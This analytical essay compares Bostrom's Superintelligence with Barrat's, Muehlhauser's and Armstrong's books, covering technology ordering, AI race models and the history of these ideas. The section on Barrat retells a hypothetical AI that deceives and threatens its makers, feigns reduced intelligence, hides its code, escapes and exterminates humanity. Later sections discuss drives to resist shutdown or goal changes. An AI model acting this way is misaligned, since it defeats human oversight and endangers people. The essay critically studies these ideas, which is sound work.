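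Even if the conjecture is true, steering research may be worthwhile. Research could stop before everything possible has been developed, for example if humanity dies out. The effects of a technology also depend on when it arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then.

Bostrom's main example was still nanotechnology. He argued that a well-designed superintelligence could reduce the risks of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. People would therefore face two great dangers if nanotechnology came first, but only one if superintelligence did. He admitted in a note that developing nanotechnology first might be better if this easier challenge taught countries to cooperate before they faced superintelligence.

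To work out how long people should wait before creating superintelligence, Bostrom divided risks into two kinds. A *state risk* lasts as long as people remain in some condition. A soldier may be shot by a sniper at any moment while his head is above the parapet, and the world runs some risk of nuclear war every year it remains divided into rival powers. A *step risk* comes from a single transition, such as crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the risk. Bostrom thought creating superintelligence might be a step risk if the takeoff was fast.

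To illustrate how these risks trade off, suppose, with invented numbers, that developing superintelligence today would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe but would end all other risks if it went well. Nanotechnology would carry a step risk of 10 per cent if it came first, and each year of waiting would add a small state risk from everything else.

| Sequence | State risk per year | Step risk of superintelligence | Chance of survival |
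|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence now | None | 20% | 80% |
| Nanotechnology now, superintelligence in 20 years | 0.1% | 20% | 71% |
| Same, but research halves the later step risk | 0.1% | 10% | 79% |
| Neither for 20 years, then superintelligence | 0.1% | 10% | 88% |
| Same, in a more dangerous world | 1% | 10% | 74% |

The fourth figure, for example, is 0.999^20 × 0.9, or about 0.88. Waiting helps in that case because 20 years of state risk add only 2 percentage points of risk, while research removes 10 points of step risk. Waiting is no longer worthwhile if the state risk is above about 0.6 per cent a year. It also helps much less if nanotechnology arrives in the meantime, so slowing AI alone might achieve little.

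Bostrom judged the current state risk to be low, and thought an existential catastrophe within a decade very unlikely if technology stayed as it was. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to part of the chapter, reports a challenge from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, but nobody has seen signs of a civilisation spreading among them. Some step on the way to such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard, and it could still be ahead of us. A runaway AI that colonised space would be visible too, so Amodei suspected that the danger lies in something else that happens before AI. But the hard step may be the origin of life, in which case we have already passed it and the lack of visible civilisations is no reason to hurry.

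Bostrom's preference for delay also depends on whose interests count. He began by giving future people the same weight as people alive now. If people who already exist, or will exist anyway, count for more, the case for speed is stronger, because almost everyone now alive will otherwise be dead within a century. In a note, he supposed that 1 per cent of people die each year and that superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. From this point of view, getting superintelligence a year sooner might be worth raising that risk to 21 per cent.

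### Whether brain emulation should come first

If controlling AI is very hard, people might do better to emulate human brains first, since emulations would at least start with something like human motives. Bostrom examined this proposal at length and was unsure. An emulated person could be selfish or cruel, and might change after gaining superhuman abilities. An emulation accurate enough to do useful work might still not reproduce the original's values.

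Research on emulation might lead to "neuromorphic" AI instead of emulations. Engineers who learned how parts of the brain work could build AI that imitates some of its features without copying a person. Bostrom thought this would probably be more dangerous than other AI, because its builders could copy mechanisms they did not understand and would not get human motives with them. He called this kind of link between two technologies a "technology coupling" and credited the term to Carl Shulman. Before speeding up a technology, people have to consider what they would have to build on the way to it and what would immediately follow.

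Emulations would also leave people, or the emulations themselves, with a second transition to face when someone built more powerful AI. If *p₁* is the risk of the first transition and *p₂* is the risk of the second for those who survive the first, the total is

*p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂*.

Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20 per cent risk and emulation carries 10 per cent. Developing emulation first is then safer only if it reduces the later risk from AI to below about 11 per cent. This is possible because emulations could do a great deal of research. Bostrom calculated that emulations running 100,000 times faster than people could do 50,000 years of thinking during a six-month lead. They would need patience, fast hardware and a project that gave them the time.

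He concluded that promoting emulation makes sense mainly for someone who is very pessimistic about people controlling AI without emulation, and not too worried about neuromorphic AI, competing powers or the second transition. That person must also expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, and want superintelligence neither very early nor very late. This answer is much more qualified than his answer in 2002, when he mentioned uploading only as a possible exception to the rule that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology.

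### A race that rewards carelessness

Differential development is harder when rival projects are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled such a race, and Bostrom summarised the results in Box 13 of the book (pp. 247–248).

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who succeeds, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

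Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse/µ*. But it already had a *1/n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous, which costs it *ε/n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s = µ/(en)*.

At that level no team can do better by changing only its own safety, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is *1 − µ/(en)*, or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. The risk rises with more teams or more enmity and falls with a larger *µ*, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

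With *µ = 2* and maximum enmity, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams would reduce the risk from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. Information is harmful because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up, and teams that know they are close will take more risks to get ahead.

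Bostrom overstated two of these results in the book. He wrote that more competitors mean more risk "in every scenario", but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability. At *µ = 10* and maximum enmity, their formula gives a risk of about 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Bostrom also wrote that each increase in information makes the race worse. In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, but when capability and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

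The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. A LessWrong commenter on *ai arms race* pointed out that a system may have to be safe in some respects to work at all. If so, teams would have a reason to take those precautions even in a close race, but not to guard against dangers that appear only after they have won.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research towards kinds of AI that offer little reward for taking risks, which is differential development within AI. They also wanted teams to merge or build trust. Bostrom added that companies could invest in one another, and proposed a norm that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. A company could support this norm with a "windfall clause", a promise to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year with everyone. The promise would cost almost nothing when made, since hardly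 any company expects to earn that much, but rivals would have less to lose by coming second.

### Whether anyone can use the principle

Even if one order of arrival is safer, people may be unable to bring it about. Bostrom saw little chance of changing the pace of computer hardware, because the commercial interests are so large. He still thought it useful to know which direction would be better, in case someone later found a way to influence it. He also noted that speeding up one technology changes the order only when the two would otherwise arrive close together. If AI would arrive in 2060 and emulation in 2063, speeding up emulation by five years would reverse the order. If emulation would otherwise arrive in 2090, the same effort would leave AI first, and might bring it sooner by leading to neuromorphic designs.

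His reply to the objection that such efforts are futile is therefore sound but limited. It shows that people can in principle influence technological development, and that researchers who ask for funding already believe this. It doesn't identify anyone who could slow AI across competing companies and countries.

Protective and dangerous research also overlap. Faster computers may help people study how to control AI, but they also make AI easier to build and may create a hardware overhang. Cooperation between projects spreads ideas about both controlling AI and making it more capable. Bostrom answered that the relative effect is what matters. Speeding up everything by the same amount would change only the dates of events, not their order.

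Bostrom used this reasoning to support enhancing human intelligence. Smarter people would make progress on AI sooner, but he expected them to make even more progress on control, because control depends more on insight and less on experiments. Developers have since learned a good deal about controlling AI by testing large language models, so this contrast now looks weaker. In his final chapter, he recommended work that would probably help in many scenarios, such as strategic analysis and recruiting careful people and donors. This avoids some of the overlap between work on AI and work on control, but largely by putting off the choice of which technologies to speed up.

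Concern about a technology's risks can also lead to the conclusion that people should start work on it at once. Bostrom reconstructed an argument of this kind from Drexler's writing on nanotechnology, and Drexler confirmed the reconstruction. In this argument, the risks are great, so society needs a long period of preparation. It will prepare only once it takes the technology seriously, which will happen only after a large research effort begins. An earlier effort would start from cruder tools and take longer, which would leave more time to prepare.

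Suppose a project would take 40 years if it began today, but only 25 if it began 20 years from now. Starting today gives society 15 more years to prepare, even though the technology arrives five years sooner. The argument works only if nothing except a large research effort will make people prepare. If a book or a public debate could make them prepare, the project would not need to start early.

Bostrom called arguments like this "second-guessing" because they rely on exploiting other people's biases to get a better response than the truth would. A participant in the reading group suggested another example, that visible progress in robotics might frighten the public into taking AI risk seriously. Bostrom also discussed the similar argument that a small disaster could be useful as a warning, but he did not endorse it.

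He did not rule out all such schemes, since someone might predict the near-term effects well enough and treat everything later as random. But he thought there was a moral case for avoiding them, because people who constantly try to outwit one another waste effort and can no longer trust what anyone says. That is a good reason for honesty, but it doesn't show which of these arguments are false. *Superintelligence 27* warns readers about "brittle arguments" in the same chapter, and Bostrom's own case for a particular order often depends on several uncertain steps, any of which could reverse the advice.

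## How the popular books chose and retold the arguments

Bostrom's reasoning about the order of technologies takes patience to follow. Nine months earlier, James Barrat had presented much of the same case as a story in *Our Final Invention*. Barrat had made documentaries for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS, and he used similar methods in the book, travelling to meet researchers, profiling them and opening with a dramatic scene. He became interested in AI when he interviewed Kurzweil in 2000, according to Berke's essay *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which compares *Our Final Invention* with books by Bostrom and Kurzweil.

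### The Busy Child

In the first chapter of *Our Final Invention*, Barrat (2013) imagines an AI called the Busy Child that rewrites its own program on a supercomputer. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3 per cent more intelligent. Its makers expect an intelligence explosion, so they have disconnected it from the internet, but only after it has collected a vast amount of human knowledge. Within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person.

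These figures are consistent, since a gain of 3 per cent has to compound about 234 times to produce a thousandfold increase, which allows about twelve minutes for each rewrite. But the calculation assumes that every rewrite adds the same percentage, which was the disputed premise in the debate over takeoff. If each gain were 1 per cent smaller than the last (3 per cent, then 2.97, then 2.94), the machine would never become more than about 20 times as intelligent as at the start. Barrat presents the premise as an event in a story before giving any argument for it.

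The Busy Child, Barrat's imagined AI, wants to get out because it can't achieve its goals if its makers switch it off. Barrat asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. The prisoner might offer the mice a recipe for cheese torte or a machine that turns rubbish into food, or promise to protect them from the cats, who are probably building their own superintelligence. The AI makes copies of itself to rehearse such strategies. It could threaten its makers, pretend to have lost its intelligence so that they connect it to other equipment for tests, or hide its own code in a gift of software.

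After escaping, the AI hides copies of itself on other computers and takes control of electricity, water and communications. It persuades people to build molecular machines, which turn the Earth into useful material. The AI neither hates nor loves people, but the machines take some of them apart and the waste heat kills the rest.

Barrat covered the intelligence explosion, the instrumental drives, the failure of boxing and human extinction in one chapter. Bostrom spread the same steps over six chapters and discussed possible exceptions to each. Barrat's version makes it much easier to see how the steps connect, but harder to see that someone could accept one step and reject the next.

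Barrat also describes Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments. Yudkowsky kept his winning arguments secret, but Barrat's prison scene suggests what a real AI might say. Barrat adds that the humans "have to lose just once", a pressure that a session of a few hours could not test. If the guards had a 1 per cent chance of giving in each day, they would have about a 97 per cent chance of giving in at least once in a year. Still, the prison scene is weaker evidence than an experiment with a real player, because Barrat decides how the guards respond.

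In his passage on molecular machines, Barrat mistakenly says that a machine copying itself every minute and a half would become more than 68 billion machines after ten hours. Reaching that number takes 36 doublings, or only 54 minutes at his rate. Ten hours is correct if each copy takes a thousand seconds, the figure in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. A review in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013) points out other slips, including "Newton's second law of thermodynamics", but says that none of them invalidates the argument. The copying error doesn't either, since growth would be very fast at both rates and it matters much more whether anyone could build such machines.

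### Good's second thoughts

Barrat's main historical discovery concerns I. J. Good, who had died in 2009. Barrat went to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had spent his last decades, to ask Good's friends how he came to think of the intelligence explosion. Gizmodo reprinted the chapter about Good as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

Barrat restored a condition that people often cut when they quote Good. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat concluded that Good did not expect people to work out by themselves how to control the machine. The condition is circular, because a machine that gives honest advice about its own control is already largely under control. Later proposals to ask an oracle how to build a safe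 AI had the same problem.

Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years, then told Barrat that Good had changed his mind. She had found among Good's papers a short autobiography that he wrote in the third person in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thought that probably only Pendleton knew it existed. In it Good recalled writing that "the survival of man" depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He called people "lemmings" and thought that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

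The document is good evidence that I. J. Good came to fear the conclusion of his founding argument, but it adds little to the argument itself. The reason he gave was competition between countries, which Vinge had stressed five years earlier, and the passage Barrat quotes doesn't mention drives or badly specified goals.

Later accounts make Good's change of mind sound firmer and more detailed than his own words do. In his first chapter, Barrat writes that Good "concluded" that superintelligence was our greatest threat, but Good had written only that he suspected it would lead to extinction. The New Statesman (2023) attributes the change to the argument that machines would amend their own programming until they weakened or outwitted any rule requiring them to be friendly. That argument is common in the later literature, but it is not the reason Good gives in the quoted passage.

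Barrat's account of where the idea came from also mixes evidence with conjecture. He suggests that Good hoped a machine could save the world because machines had helped Britain break German codes, though he admits that the connection is not direct. He lists President Kennedy's assassination among the events that may have been on Good's mind. But Good had given the talks behind his paper by January 1963, and Kennedy was killed that November.

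Barrat has better evidence that neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, influenced Good. Good said in a 1996 interview that studying them had led him to write the paper. IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns, and he thought such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to produce an intelligent machine. Barrat worried that people could see a neural network's inputs and outputs but could not understand what happens in between, and he concluded that nobody could ever verify that such systems were safe.

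### What Barrat took from Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

Barrat took from Vinge the argument that fear would not stop the development of superintelligence, because every advance in automation gives someone an economic or military advantage. He also repeated Vinge's comparison with mutually assured destruction, the Cold War policy in which each side avoided nuclear war because the other could destroy it. Barrat thought AI was worse because many projects would work in secret. "No one will know who is ahead, so everyone will assume someone else is," he writes in a passage that a reader posted to Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*.

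Barrat's account conflicts with the model of an AI race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in the same year, in which teams usually take fewer risks when they know less about one another. But teams in the model correctly estimate their chances of winning, while Barrat's always fear that they are behind. Whether secrecy makes a race safer or more dangerous would therefore depend on whether real projects tend to overestimate their rivals.

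Barrat took exponential trends from Kurzweil but rejected his optimism. He reported Kurzweil's estimate that laptops would have the raw processing power of a human brain by about 2020, "though not the intelligence". He attributed Moore's law to competition between chip makers and pointed out that it is not a law of nature. He kept the word "singularity", which Bostrom later dropped, and explained its main senses. For Kurzweil, it is a period beginning around 2045 in which technological change irreversibly transforms human life.

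Barrat answered doubts about timing by arguing that even a small chance of human extinction deserves more urgent attention than a likely but moderate harm. As Berke describes it, this argument needs only a probability above zero. Barrat's stated thesis is the much stronger claim that extinction is "not just possible, but likely" unless people begin preparing very carefully. The argument from a small chance is enough to justify research, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

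Yudkowsky supplied much of the rest, including the claim that an AI need not hate people to use their atoms. Barrat illustrated the danger of badly chosen goals. He wrote that an AI told to keep people safe might imprison them at home, one told to end hunger might roast every chicken on Earth, and one told to make people happy might put them on life support and stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom also used the last example, as a case of perverse instantiation.

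Barrat concluded that people would have to give an AI either "a very big library of preferred behaviors" or a reliable way to work out what they prefer. Bostrom described a similar choice between a list of values and indirect normativity. But Barrat explained CEV, the best-known attempt at the second option, only briefly, so his readers learn why someone might want such a procedure but little about how it could go wrong.

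### Omohundro's drives in a paper and in a story

Barrat devotes a chapter to Omohundro's argument that most goals give an AI the same instrumental aims. He uses Omohundro's earlier list of four drives. Omohundro's 2008 list adds a drive to protect the system's goals. Barrat covers this idea in his story about an AI called the Busy Child, whose makers wonder whether it is too late to make it friendly. He writes that it would probably not let them change its program unless it was sure the change would help it reach its existing goals.

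In the abstract of his 2008 paper, Omohundro argues that AI systems must be "carefully designed to prevent them from behaving in harmful ways". He expects even an AI with harmless goals to do harm without such design, though it is natural to assume otherwise.

In Barrat's retelling of Omohundro's argument, self-preservation is where AI "jumps the safety wall separating machines from tooth and claw". He writes that the prospect of switching itself off agitates a chess-playing robot, and the prospect of destruction "makes it downright angry". He then gives Omohundro's actual reason, that a machine can't achieve its goals if it is "dead". A robot without emotions would have the same reason to resist, so the anger adds nothing to the explanation.

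The story shows where the argument could lead, which few readers would work out from a definition of a drive. A robot might use all the resources that humanity now uses just to check whether this is the right moment to turn itself off. Bostrom later made a similar point about an AI that keeps recounting its paperclips. Barrat also reasons that a machine that expects to live for a very long time has reason to remove threats that might not appear for a thousand years, and he asks whether people wouldn't always be such a threat.

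But attacking people helps the machine only if the threat they pose would harm it more than the attack would, including the loss of anything they provide. A machine that depends on human engineers to run its power stations has reason to keep them alive. Barrat mentions that self-defence has drawbacks, and his phrase "Without explicit instructions otherwise" preserves some of Omohundro's condition, but these qualifications are easy to miss next to the image of an angry robot.

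He also called the drives "inherent in all goal-driven systems" in one passage and wrote in another that they are not intrinsic qualities of rational agents. Both could be true if "inherent" means that almost any goal makes these aims useful, and "intrinsic" means that the machine wants them for their own sake. Bostrom avoided much of this confusion by dropping the word "drive".

Barrat warned in his first chapter against imagining a superintelligent AI as homicidal, like the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Berke still summed up the AI in his book as "a killing machine", though she added that it might destroy the planet's resources unwittingly. Barrat kept Omohundro's argument, but his language encouraged some of the misunderstanding he wanted to prevent.

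### Cyberweapons, armies and secretive companies

Barrat gave more attention than the early theorists to the people and institutions that might build a dangerous AI. He listed Google, DARPA (the American military's research agency), Goertzel's company Novamente and Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems among the organisations developing advanced AI. He wrote that 56 countries had battlefield robots or were developing them, and that people discussing the ethics of AI rarely talked to the people developing it.

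Barrat used Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and became public in 2010, to support the story of the Busy Child's escape. The example is useful because it shows that software can destroy physical equipment, and because the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Barrat also claimed that Stuxnet had cut the cost of a terrorist attack on the American electrical grid to about a million dollars.

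Stuxnet supports one part of the argument, that a program without a body could do great damage. It is not evidence that an AI would try to, because people designed the worm and chose its target. It is a better precedent for governments misusing software than for a machine pursuing its own goals.

Barrat's claims about secrecy are harder to check, since a lack of public evidence can mean that a project is secret or that it doesn't exist. He thought Google must be working on human-level AI, although Peter Norvig, its director of research, denied it. In a review on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey (2014) replied that Barrat had shown only that Google would want such an AI. The company might have wanted one and still thought it couldn't build it. In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company that openly aimed to build general AI. So Barrat was right about where Google was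 heading, but his evidence about what it was doing in 2013 was weak.

### Safety proposals and missing analysis

Barrat gave less space to solutions. The most developed one in the book is Omohundro's plan to reach advanced AI in stages, with a mathematical proof of safety at each, so that people would never have to rely on a powerful machine that nobody had examined. Engineers would begin with computers they could prove reliable. They would use these to design provably safe devices that could act on the physical world. Next they would build factories that could make only the kinds of devices they already trusted.

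The plan is meant to counter the drives by preventing harmful behaviour before a machine is intelligent enough to resist. But a proof covers only what its authors wrote down. They might prove that a robot never applies more than a certain force to a human body and forget that it could lock someone in a room. The plan also needs time, and Barrat's own account of secret races suggests that competitors would not wait for the proofs. Barrat quotes Kurzweil's more pessimistic view that no purely technical safeguard can work, because a greater intelligence would find a way around it.

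Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, reviewed Barrat's book for Scientific American in October 2013 and called it "quite weak" on solutions, which he said took up only about half a chapter. He suggested that people also needed ways to redirect the economic and military pressures Barrat described, and that a ban on high-frequency trading might be a good place to start.

Barrat's book has nothing like Bostrom's equation for the speed of a takeoff or his comparison of technological leads in the Cold War. Barrat writes that the first advanced AI able to improve itself "is already the winner", while Bostrom spends a chapter on whether it would be. Barrat also imagines a thousand or ten thousand superintelligences at work at once, which seems to conflict with a single winner. Bostrom addresses that problem in separate chapters on one dominant AI and on many competing ones.

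A book of interviews for a general audience has little room for equations, which explains some of these omissions. But Barrat could have asked his interviewees why an AI would take days rather than years to pass human intelligence, and reported their disagreement without mathematics.

### The reviewers

Much of the strongest praise for *Our Final Invention* came from people with a stake in the subject. In a comment on Macmillan's page for the book, Muehlhauser called it "the best book yet written" on the most important problem of the century. Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides. Hibbard praised it for explaining the danger of design mistakes to general readers, although he had spent years arguing with Yudkowsky about what those mistakes were.

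Baum admired the clear writing and the portraits of researchers, and welcomed the book as an answer to Kurzweil's "dangerously optimistic" tone. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. He was less convinced than Barrat that disaster was coming. He wrote that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, and that a study he conducted in 2009 found that even specialists in general AI disagreed about what would happen and when. But he thought the possibility alone justified serious attention.

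McCluskey's more basic complaint was that Barrat was "insufficiently curious about why many people who claim to be AI experts disagree". Barrat treated critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly about the arguments. In McCluskey's experience, critics who ignored one step had often considered another and rejected it. For example, someone who expects a takeoff to last years may see little need to study the first AI's goals, because people would have time to correct them, and explaining the goals again won't persuade that person.

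McCluskey thought a takeoff within hours was the weakest claim in Barrat's book, because many people who had worked on general AI considered it too improbable to discuss and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. He also wanted to know whether someone who saw only a 1 per cent chance of the first general AI conquering the world should worry. He was disappointed that Barrat's examples of an advanced society meeting a less advanced one all concerned Europeans and Native Americans, and suggested adding Japan's renewed contact with the West, which had a very different outcome.

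In the *New Yorker* in October 2013, the psychologist Gary Marcus doubted the claim about drives because existing AI systems showed no sign of wanting to preserve themselves or gather resources. He acknowledged that this could change as machines became more intelligent, and thought Barrat was right to raise the question. His observation is weak evidence against Omohundro's claim, because the systems of 2013 were not advanced enough to plan around a threat to their goals, and Omohundro was writing about systems that were.

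McCluskey's criticism is the most damaging because Barrat, who had access to researchers on several sides, was well placed to set out exactly where they disagreed. Doing so could have made the book more useful to a doubtful reader while keeping it a good story.

### Barrat in 2023 and 2025

In a new preface to the 2023 edition, Barrat wrote that he was frightened. He criticised technology executives for releasing powerful systems to the public and pointed out that large language models had abilities nobody had planned. New Statesman quotes his remark that ChatGPT has "unexpected emergent properties, not all of which have been discovered".

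Those abilities support his 2013 warning that people would not understand what happened inside neural networks. They do not confirm the story of the Busy Child, because GPT-4 gained them when engineers trained a very large network on a great deal of text, not by rewriting its own code every few minutes.

Barrat took the title of his second book on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion* (September 2025), from Good. Publishers Weekly called it a "bleak survey" and reported his argument that generative AI could lead to a superintelligence a million times more intelligent than people. He also discussed harms that had already appeared, such as propaganda and bias. His main conclusion had hardly changed in twelve years, but he now applied it to generative AI.

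### Two short books from MIRI

Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* begins with how its readers think rather than with a machine. Muehlhauser describes losing the evangelical faith of his upbringing and later coming across Good's paragraph. He then spends several chapters on rationality, including one on why Spock, the emotionless *Star Trek* officer, is a poor model of it and another on why human brains are badly suited to thinking about AI.

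He turns to superintelligence only after this. He argues that there is plenty of room above human ability, that nothing in nature guarantees a good outcome, and that human values are complex and fragile. He discusses the intelligence explosion near the end. In the next chapter, on solutions, he compares humanity to a boulder balanced on a mountain top, which must eventually roll down one side or another. He wants safety research to move faster than research on making AI more capable. The last chapter describes the good future that a well-designed superintelligence could bring.

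This order suits a reader who rejects the conclusion because it sounds like science fiction. It works less well for an expert with a specific objection, such as Hanson's doubt that one project could get far ahead of the rest, because a lesson on bias doesn't answer it. Muehlhauser kept Good's intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's account of human values, but gave no chapter to boxing, oracles or a world of many competing AIs.

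Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014) opens by making fun of the *Terminator* films. A killer robot resents being sent back in time to destroy a piece of software in a badly guarded university computer room. The software turns out to be more dangerous than the robot, which introduces Armstrong's first argument, that intelligence gives more power than strength. He then argues that an AI with human skills could become very powerful simply because people could copy it and run it faster. His case therefore depends less on recursive self-improvement than Barrat's does.

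In the middle of the book, Armstrong explains why an AI might follow a command literally, why people can't easily state what they want, and why a set of values that is nearly right could still lead to disaster. Most of this comes from Yudkowsky's work on the complexity of value, but Armstrong leaves out the mathematics and the history of the debate.

Armstrong also wrote a chapter about the experts, whose disagreement McCluskey thought Barrat had neglected. Armstrong had studied past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and concluded that specialists were no better at predicting this than anyone else. That is a reason to distrust confident dates, both near and distant, but it doesn't address some experts' doubts that a takeoff would be fast or that an AI would have dangerous goals.

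Armstrong ended the book by asking readers to support research on the problem. He gave no chapter to oracles or to races between AI projects, although he had written papers on both.

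## Who is credited, and how forum ideas became an academic book

Barrat interviewed many of the people whose ideas he used, so his readers can usually tell who thought of what. That is harder to tell in *Superintelligence*, and some readers have accused Bostrom of putting an Oxford name on Yudkowsky's work. Goertzel came close to making that accusation in his 2015 review, where one heading reads "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". He thought Yudkowsky had already articulated all of the book's "Big Ideas".

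Elsewhere in the review Goertzel made a weaker claim. He wrote in the abstract only that nearly all the core ideas appeared in Yudkowsky's thinking "previously or concurrently". He admitted that his summary was not quite fair to Bostrom, who had contributed many detailed ideas, and recalled that he knew most of the book's themes from Bostrom's own papers. The Extropians list, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued in 1998, helps show who had an idea first.

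### The exchange of December 1998

In November 1998 Bostrom told the list that several futures might be possible after the singularity, and that human choices beforehand might determine which one came about. He was disagreeing with Yudkowsky, who thought the world after the singularity could take care of itself.

Yudkowsky started from the premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is. On 4 December Bostrom disputed this, writing that everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know some moral truths, they can't assume that causing a singularity is right whatever happens to them. He thought it would be right to wait a year if that would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving.

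Three hours later, Yudkowsky replied that people should leave moral obligations to the superintelligences. He wrote that "we have a REAL problem" if the superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

Bostrom's answer contains an early version of the orthogonality thesis, fourteen years before he gave it that name. Yudkowsky (1998) quoted the answer at length in his reply of 6 December. Bostrom was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He expected a superintelligence to recognise good and bad, but saw whether it would act on this knowledge as a separate question. He therefore wanted its makers to give it strong moral drives and a morality that valued human survival.

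Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct moral answers instead of giving it a particular set. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined an AI with too rigid a definition keeping people alive and screaming for trillions of years, forbidding them to upload themselves or relieve their boredom. He estimated that building constraints into an AI had a 1 per cent chance of leading to paradise rather than extermination. If people also had to accept such constraints as they became more intelligent, he divided that chance by 100, to one in 10,000.

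Bostrom (1998) answered on 7 December that people had to define a moral system that valued their survival and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. Yudkowsky had asked what would happen if they got it wrong, and Bostrom replied, "Then possibly we're fucked." He considered the endless screaming unlikely and suggested, as a safeguard, a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence.

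The next day Bostrom told another member, John Clark, that the trick was to choose a superintelligence's values so that it would not want to hurt people, rather than to coerce it. His book makes the same distinction between motivation selection and capability control. In February 1999 Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would probably not have goals at all. Bostrom replied that intelligent action requires a goal but not an emotion, and gave the example of a cold but shrewd military commander who wants only to defeat the enemy.

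### What passed between them

The messages show Bostrom separating intelligence from good motives while Yudkowsky was still arguing against him, so not every central idea went from Yudkowsky to Bostrom. That doesn't make the idea Bostrom's invention, since Hume's account of motivation already suggests it. The messages also don't establish that Bostrom changed Yudkowsky's mind. Yudkowsky rejected the point at the time and later credited his own work for his change of mind.

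Yudkowsky was ahead of Bostrom on another problem, which Bostrom later called perverse instantiation. His example of people kept alive and screaming is an early case of it. In 1998 Bostrom thought this risk was small and that a few sensible safeguards could reduce it further, but in 2014 he described how repeated attempts to repair a simple goal would fail.

Yudkowsky's wish for an AI that looks for the right answers also has a counterpart in the book, indirect normativity, which gives the AI a procedure for finding values. Its makers still have to choose the procedure and make the AI care about the result, as Bostrom wanted. Yudkowsky had worked out CEV in the meantime, so Bostrom's idea can't simply be traced to this exchange.

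Yudkowsky and Bostrom were closer on timing. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not morally care when the singularity happened, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so, because the chance of success mattered more than the date. Bostrom's example of waiting a year depends on the same judgement. But Bostrom thought that delay could give people time to take precautions, while Yudkowsky thought that it would always make things worse, mainly because humanity might destroy itself first. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" developed the argument that safety matters more than speed, but the two messages were sent only three hours apart, so it makes little sense to credit either man with making the argument first.

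The table lists dated statements by both, which need not be the first that either made.

| Idea | Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives | December 1998 | Argued against it in 1998, accepted it between 2000 and 2003 |
| Singleton | November 1998 | Used the word in December 1998 |
| A well-meant goal can backfire | Thought the risk slim in 1998, stressed it in 2014 | December 1998 |
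| An AI that treats its goals as guesses | 2014 | 2001 |
| CEV | 2014 | 2004 |
| Optimization power and resource overhangs | 2014 | 2008 |

The last row is the best evidence for Goertzel's side. Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed relies on vocabulary that Yudkowsky used in his debate with Hanson six years earlier. A reader who knew only the book could easily think Bostrom coined all of it.

### How the book gives credit

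Bostrom wrote in his acknowledgments (p. ix) that while he was working on the book, some of his ideas had "seeped out" into a wider conversation and he had taken in others from outside. He said he had tried to be careful with citations, but that the influences were "too many to fully document".

Bostrom then thanked sixty people for discussions, including Yudkowsky and Hanson. The list is alphabetical, so Yudkowsky comes last, and it doesn't distinguish his contribution from those of Elon Musk or the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A second list thanks eleven people for especially detailed comments, including Muehlhauser and Shulman but not Yudkowsky. Omohundro is in neither list, though Bostrom took the central idea of instrumental goals from him.

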